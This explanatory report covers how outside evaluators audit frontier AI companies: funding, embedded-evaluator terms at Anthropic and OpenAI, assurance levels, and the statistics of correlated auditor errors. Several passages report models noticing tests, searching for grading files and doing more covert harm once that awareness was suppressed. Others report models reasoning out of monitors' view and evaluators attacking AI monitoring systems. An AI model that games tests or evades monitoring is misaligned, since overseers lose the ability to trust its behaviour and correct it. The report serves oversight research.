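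Even a well-funded auditor can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. METR lists 15 model evaluations, of which 12 were partnerships with developers, including every evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

It is hard to tell how much this affects METR's findings, because readers can't see any criticism that evaluators decided to leave out. The Hugging Face investigators worried about discouraging future invitations, but METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report even though it had relied on Anthropic for the data.

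Free use of models is easier to replace. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in July 2026. That would more than cover the free use that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators, so an evaluator with a similar grant could pay for its own use of released models.

Auditors can depend on donors too. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, far more than any of its other recent grants to the organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor is less likely than a client to care about the verdict on one model, but may care about the general conclusion. An evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophic risks might find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than after a reassuring one. Epoch AI publishes its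 larger donations, so readers can take them into account.

Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks to measure how well AI models do professional tasks. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invests in AI developers, led Vals AI's 2026 funding round. The startup said its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and its number of customers had doubled.

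Selling evaluations could make Vals AI less dependent on any one source of money than a nonprofit with a few large donors, depending on who its customers are. A bank choosing between models wants accurate results, but a developer would rather see its own model do well. There are only a few leading developers, so losing one as a customer could be expensive. Investors who paid for a share of a $400 million company also expect it to keep growing, which makes it harder to turn away a large customer.

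Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture looks more like a conventional audit. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to embed staff who test Anthropic's safeguards. The two companies also have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. Like Andersen, Accenture therefore has other business with the company it checks, though much of the partnership's revenue may come from Accenture's customers rather than from Anthropic.

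Anthropic itself says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, paid for mainly by the leading AI companies, that would select and pay the assessors. This would resemble the first two parts of the Gujarat reform. Someone would still need to re-examine a sample of the assessments, and the fund could not make a company open an unreleased model to an assessor the company disliked.

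## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators, outside groups whose staff work inside the company's offices and systems. They can see much more than earlier testers could, but each company still decides who comes in and, to varying degrees, what they may look at and publish.

### Why evaluators wanted to come inside

AI companies have let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI traces its practice back to GPT-4, when it gave independent teams early versions before release. Outside testers usually send the model tasks and read its answers. They learn what the model did in the test, but not what it did during training or how the company's own staff use it.

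This is a growing problem because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of such awareness of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program. When researchers suppressed the awareness, the models did more covert harm, so their earlier good behaviour was partly a response to the test. An invoice agent with this ability might notice that the test suppliers have no payment history and check their bills more carefully than those of real suppliers.

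Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including access to the model's internals. An evaluator could use training records to check whether the company had accidentally rewarded cheating, and logs of everyday use to see how the model behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test.

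Evaluators who arrive a week before release are too late to test a model during training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a more sophisticated approach in which testers return at intervals, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best or when a company connects new tools to a released model.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider could. But it argues that detecting deception in a model takes skills that building the model does not, and that an evaluator can spread the cost of those skills over several developers. This requires several developers to give the evaluator access. Apollo does this work, so it would benefit from that access.

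### Who approved the earlier reports

Before these arrangements, the terms varied widely between reviews. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation. Both sides revised their texts before publication. Exchanges like this can correct mistakes, but readers see only the final versions.

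METR could still publish an unfavourable assessment. In May 2026, it wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The terms at OpenAI were stricter. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top, so readers know that OpenAI had a say, but they can't tell how the post would have read otherwise.

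Both companies also tested closer access on a small scale. In the spring, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its monitoring. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

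That last term is worse for readers than an ordinary, visible redaction, because they can't tell that anything is missing.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

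METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

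The press accounts differ on whether the exceptions limit what METR can see or what it can publish. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data, privileged information and some architecture details that METR may have to leave out of its reports. The difference matters because METR can take account of a secret it has seen even if it can't publish it. Clubic's account suggests a compromise for architecture, which Anthropic generally withholds but tries to share after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

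METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is here. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
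- In the third tier, they have similar publication rights and nearly the access of an employee.

Anthropic may move SecureBio to a higher tier after SecureBio's review. This lets Anthropic build trust gradually, but it also gives an evaluator in the first tier a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic reads the review before deciding on promotion.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work at Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would not meet that standard because of its partnership with Anthropic.

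### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Each has a different job.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
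2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, somebody would be able to detect this.

These claims are specific enough that the evidence could prove them false, so Apollo's work is closer to an audit than an open-ended investigation would be.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. At the time, METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

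Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he seems to be right. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A consultant can make models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

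The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Payment | None, because METR refuses payment for risk assessments | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
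| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, with exceptions for customer data, legal advice and architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo has to involve OpenAI first | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
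| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation of what employees say | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Appeal | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how limits affected its conclusions | OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee |

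Under Apollo's rule about employees, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct, or look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest and Apollo finds no independent evidence, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

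The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do damage. But it makes the company's agreement matter most when the company would prefer silence. How much readers learn then depends largely on how specific Apollo can be about a refusal, since "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement" would tell them very little.

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Readers might then see a serious accusation with little evidence behind it, and OpenAI could dismiss it as unproven.

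Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing results on internal-only models, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These may be the models that matter most, because they can be newer than anything on sale and OpenAI's staff may already be using them. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take complaints. The committee is separate from OpenAI's managers but still part of OpenAI's governance, so these complaints do not go to an outside body.

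### Employee-like access and AEF-1

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall short of this. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who could speak only to colleagues on a list, and couldn't see what the rest were discussing, would struggle to do her job.

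OpenAI also limited METR's work to less than METR had proposed, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had proposed in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the acknowledgment comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

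OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge by six technology companies, and did not mention Altman's promise. He hopes the pilots are a step towards keeping that promise but worries that OpenAI is backing away from it.

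Anthropic has come closer to keeping its own promise, at least with METR. This is less true of its first tier. SecureBio needs approval to publish anything, while Transluce and Apollo do not. Which company looks more open therefore depends on the evaluator.

AEF-1, a standard written by an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, defines minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. These conditions are less demanding than employee-like access, so an assessment could meet the standard without the access Altman promised. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under, and will also list which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Documenting restrictions doesn't remove them, but if several evaluators describe their terms in the same format, readers can compare them more easily than announcements that each company words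 in its own way.

The assessments are much longer than the four business days SecureBio had with Astra. Transluce's lasts six weeks, or 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and Apollo's lasts four months, or more than 80 working days.

It is too early to judge what these arrangements produce. Transluce can't finish before mid-January 2027, and Apollo plans two reports at the end of a longer assignment. The best early evidence is METR's November review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR was free to contradict Anthropic, but the redactions in the review show that a company can leave readers unable to check a conclusion even when it has no veto. The review began before the October announcement, so it only partly tests the new terms.

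### Secrets on both sides

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could carry them to the other, even unintentionally. Clubic reports that the METR team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements and does not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Publishing a detailed account of how to evade a company's monitoring would also help hackers, and perhaps agents that read it.

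Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards that would let evaluators study a model's internals remotely while protecting both sides' data. Good safeguards would weaken the case for refusing access, because the company could control what information leaves its systems instead of what the evaluator sees.

Evaluators also need to keep some of their tests secret from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. This becomes harder when evaluators work on the developer's machines. If an auditor ran its withheld invoices on the vendor's laptop, for example, the vendor could record them and adjust the agent until it passed, and the auditor's next result would mean much less. Embedding an evaluator can therefore make results from withheld tests less reliable while improving other kinds of evidence.

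The hardest disputes are about information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If a company found a way for its models to reason without putting the reasoning into words, rivals would want to know how, and so would anyone trying to work out whether people could still monitor the models. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that overlaps like this lead to disputes and redactions.

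Apollo suggests that the evaluator review such material in private and report only the conclusion. This seems a fair compromise when the evaluator has little to gain from pleasing the company. The suggestion also supports redacting details more than it supports barring every result on internal-only models. For example, reporting that a model deceived its testers in 8% of cases would reveal almost nothing about how to build it, although it might alert rivals that a new model exists.

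### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

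Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. In their open letter, the three researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

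OpenAI says all three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says an internal investigation found a serious breach that the researchers do not mention in their letter. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and will continue to work with outside assessors. The November agreements are consistent with that last claim.

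OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and it is unclear what information the researchers shared, who received it, or which rule they broke. METR declined to comment. The researchers may have handed over unrelated trade secrets, which a company can reasonably forbid, or answered questions about the incident under investigation, which an evaluator needs employees to do. Outsiders can't tell which, and the answer may differ among the three. OpenAI may have legal reasons to say little about former employees, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

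Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Apollo's list of approved employees partly does this, because those on it know that they may talk.

Other employees are in a worse position. If one of them approaches Apollo about a problem, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees would approach Apollo on those terms so soon after the dismissals, particularly if the problem concerned their manager. In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, which would give these employees a way to raise such problems.

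### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside to spot dangers to the public early. An AI company also knows more about its risks than outsiders do.

US bank examiners can demand records by law, and the regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in, and it has no power to order anything. Its main power is to publish its findings, which bank examiners usually can't do because theirs are confidential. Publication works only if customers, investors or officials respond to it, much as Gujarat's factories cleaned up only where they expected the regulator to act.

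Outside evaluators have to request documents from an AI company, but a court can sometimes order the company to hand over ones it would not have shown them. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, however. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

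Team size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people dividing up the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack, and spending one minute on each, would need nearly five weeks of full-time work. They could leave much of the reading to AI models, as the investigators of that attack did.

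METR could grow, though not quickly. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The shortage also makes it difficult to rotate staff. Krell notes that examiners at large banks rotate, which helps to prevent them from growing too close to the people they examine. If METR replaced two people a year on its six-person team, the team would lose a third of its experience at Anthropic each time.

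After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks. His 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up, even though they had legal powers and did not depend on the banks for their salaries. It also found that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

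METR's staff will share an office with people who are friendly, well informed and worried about many of the same risks. That helps the work, but may also make it harder to write that a colleague's safeguards are inadequate. METR's right to publish offers some protection, because other researchers can notice if its reports become milder. Beim recommended hiring examiners who were willing to speak up and then encouraging them to do so. METR could do both without anyone's permission.

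### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for comparing such arrangements. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At AAL-4, they verify continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few.

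Outsiders can match the 2026 arrangements to AALs only roughly, because much depends on contract details they can't see. Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1 best, since it covers selected tests for six weeks and OpenAI decides on each request for more. Apollo's assignment is longer and extends to training and internal use, so it may go somewhat beyond AAL-1. But OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo then has to take the company's word for what it can't see.

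METR's team at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. The team can examine the company's practices as well as its models, and can follow up a surprising answer by asking someone else or checking internal systems. Whether it deserves that rating depends partly on how often Anthropic withholds relevant details about architecture from the team.

None of the arrangements comes near AAL-4. The simplest test is whether the company could hide a whole training run. The six METR staff can search the systems that Anthropic has opened to them, but they might never learn of a model that Anthropic trained on separate computers without telling its risk teams. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. To rule it out, METR would need to account for all of the company's computing, which would take far more access than an ordinary employee has.

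## Measuring how independent an audit is

The assurance levels mostly describe how much auditors examine and how much they take on trust. But an auditor could examine the invoice agent thoroughly and still share its blind spots, for example by using the same language model. Professional codes for accountants treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. In their September 2026 paper, Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor (P, for "principal"), which technical components the auditor shares with the agent (S, for "substrate"), and who could have altered the evidence (E).

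| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor and the agent share | E: what the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the agent's provider controls |
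| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed, hash-linked records with an outside witness |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned its behaviour from data, and no route to the data | Records from attested execution |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered evidence can support any conclusion. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get an overall grade of 0 if it used the agent's model and relied on the agent's own account.

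Suppose the manufacturer's internal audit department sets up a second agent to repeat the invoice agent's matching. The second agent runs on the same model family, uses the same connectors and reads the vendor's logs. This audit gets P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, so its overall grade is 0. The invoice agent would get the same grade for reviewing itself.

Now suppose the vendor hires an outside audit firm that uses another company's model and its own tools. The firm reads hash-linked records with an outside witness, so P = 2 and E = 2. But the vendor won't disclose which model its agent runs on. S can be no higher than 1, because two products with different names may use the same model. The overall grade is 1, and it would rise to 2 if the vendor disclosed that its agent runs on a different model from the audit firm's.

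P is hard to apply when three roles are involved. If the manufacturer hired the firm and had a contractual right of access, P could arguably be 3 for an audit of the vendor. But if the audit also covered the payment limits the manufacturer chose, the manufacturer would be paying for an audit of itself. METR's team at Anthropic is also hard to score, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic but has no enforceable right to be there.

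### The chance that both miss a fault

S is graded because a second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose the agent misses a faulty invoice with probability pA and the auditor misses it with probability pB. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability pA pB.

For the general case, give the agent a variable that equals 1 when it misses and 0 otherwise, and do the same for the auditor. The product of the two variables is 1 only when both miss, so the average of the product is the probability that both miss. The covariance is this average minus the product of the separate averages:

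Covariance = Pr(both miss) − pA pB

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(pA(1−pA)) and √(pB(1−pB)). Rearranging gives:

Pr(both miss) = pA pB + ρ √(pA(1−pA) pB(1−pB))

Suppose the builder and the auditor each miss 20% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.04. At ρ = 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so three times as many faults get through. At ρ = 1, it is 0.20, and the auditor catches nothing the builder missed.

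The manufacturer can also use the formula to estimate ρ, for example by planting 1,000 faulty invoices and counting the misses. If the agent and the auditor each missed 200, including 120 that both missed, ρ would be (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. This only works with faults the manufacturer already knows about, because it can't count faults that it, the agent and the auditor all missed.

A company might hope to make up for correlation by hiring more auditors. If n auditors have the same correlation ρ with each other, the average of their verdicts is as informative as that of

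n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. Ten auditors at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. No number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 2. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a city than interviewing ten strangers.

This count applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes. In many audits, only one auditor needs to report a fault, so the audit misses it only when all of them do. How often that happens depends on why their misses are correlated.

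### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when two supposedly separate parts fail because both depend on the same component. Suppose the software that passes invoices to the agent cuts off everything after the tenth page. An auditor that reads invoices through the same software will miss a false charge on page eleven, however good its model is.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of such failures from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared component makes everyone who uses it miss the fault. Otherwise, each party misses independently with a residual probability q. Each party's total miss rate is then p = γ + (1 − γ)q. The chance that the agent and k auditors on the same components all miss is

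γ + (1 − γ)q^(k+1)

The second term shrinks towards zero as the company adds auditors, but the first stays the same, so the chance of missing a fault can't fall below γ. If an auditor built on different components misses faults independently of the agent, both miss a fault with probability pA pB, which can be lower than γ.

This is the basis for the claim that one auditor built on different components works better than any number of auditors built on shared ones. The table shows two tests of that claim, both assuming that every auditor has the same total miss rate as the agent.

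| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause probability γ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Residual miss rate q | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total miss rate p | 0.19 | 0.307 |
| All miss: one auditor on different components | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| All miss: one auditor on shared components | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| All miss: two auditors on shared components | 0.101 | 0.037 |
| All miss: unlimited auditors on shared components | 0.10 | 0.01 |

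The claim holds in the first case but fails in the second, where two auditors on shared components do better than one on different components. Most misses in the second case are due to chance, so another attempt can catch what the first missed. The paper states that the claim requires pA pB to be less than γ, and repeating the claim without that condition overstates it.

In the first case, the auditor on different components could miss up to 52% of faults and still beat any number of auditors on shared components, because 0.19 × 0.52 is just under 0.10.

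Another weakness of the claim is that an auditor whose misses are fully independent of the agent's may not exist. With the paper's assumed values, the agent misses 10% of faults, and 4.9% of faults get past both the agent and one auditor from a different vendor (S = 2). Full independence would lower that to 1%, but 4.9% is still better than the 9% floor for auditors who share everything with the agent.

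The size of γ is also hard to estimate. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, pointed out that the correlation between pairs of auditors isn't enough to determine it, because some faults may be hard, so that most auditors miss them but a few catch them. For one correlation that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, the common-cause model predicts that nine reviewers would all miss 4.6% of faults, while a model based on difficulty predicts 0.9% and no floor. Both models give the same result for two reviewers, so a test needs at least three to distinguish them.

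### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. This method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

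Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

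The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced fewer than 130 such cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, where the threshold was 2.33.

Sharing a teacher or a classroom doesn't explain this, because the common faults Knight and Leveson had examined all occurred at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes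 and leaves the common ones.

The experiment used small programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method has become popular again because language models make it cheap to write many versions.

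The experiment suggests that S can't capture all correlation in audits. The students' programs shared no code except a small function for comparing numbers, yet they failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. An auditor with S = 3 may still miss faults that are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and treat zero correlation between reviewers with no shared components as an assumption.

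### Correlated AI judges

AI auditors may have even more in common than the students did, because companies train their models on similar data in similar ways. Ghanem and Al-Bander base their estimate for auditors from different vendors on *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

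The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models count as 2.2 independent ones by the formula for n auditors. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

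Using models from different companies barely made the judges more independent. Pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each family counted as 1.9 independent judges.

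Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google models.

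Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

These results cast doubt on whether S = 2 is much better than S = 1, since using another vendor's model is a large part of the difference between them. The results are not decisive, because judging short texts is different from auditing an agent. Separate tools and safety filters could also help in ways these experiments did not measure.

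A less accurate auditor may leave fewer faults undetected if its errors are less correlated with the agent's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones, although the small models were much less accurate, at about 66%. Suppose the invoice agent misses 8% of faults. If an equally accurate auditor has a correlation of 0.56 with the agent, both miss about 4.8% of faults. If a weaker auditor misses 34% of faults but has a correlation of 0.07, both miss about 3.6%. However, the weaker auditor would probably raise many more false alarms for someone to check.

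Ghanem and Al-Bander propose using ordinary software wherever possible. A fixed program that compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice shares no training with the agent, and anyone can rerun it. It can still read faulty data through the agent's connector, or contain a misunderstanding that its programmer shares with whoever set up the agent. It also detects only the problems its programmer thought to check for.

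### From the agent's own account to attested records

Even an auditor with nothing in common with the agent can reach the wrong conclusion if someone has altered the evidence. The E grades depend on who could alter the evidence without being detected.

At grade 0, the auditor has only the agent's own account, such as a monthly report that the agent had matched 3,000 invoices and found no problems, and has no way to check it against what happened.

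At grade 1, the auditor reads logs that the vendor's servers recorded while the agent worked. The agent can't edit these logs, but the vendor and anyone else with control of the servers can.

Grade 2 makes later changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any record into a short code that changes if the record does. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log includes the code of the row before it, so an edited row no longer matches the code stored in the next row.

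A hash tree does the same for a large set of records more efficiently. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a standard for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites, uses such a tree. In a small example, a made-up hash function combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 7 and the second by 3, adding the results and keeping the last three digits. For each payment, the two numbers are the supplier's number and the amount.

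| Payment | Supplier | Amount | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 400 | 284 |
| B | 31 | 980 | 157 |
| C | 8 | 1,200 | 656 |
| D | 44 | 300 | 208 |

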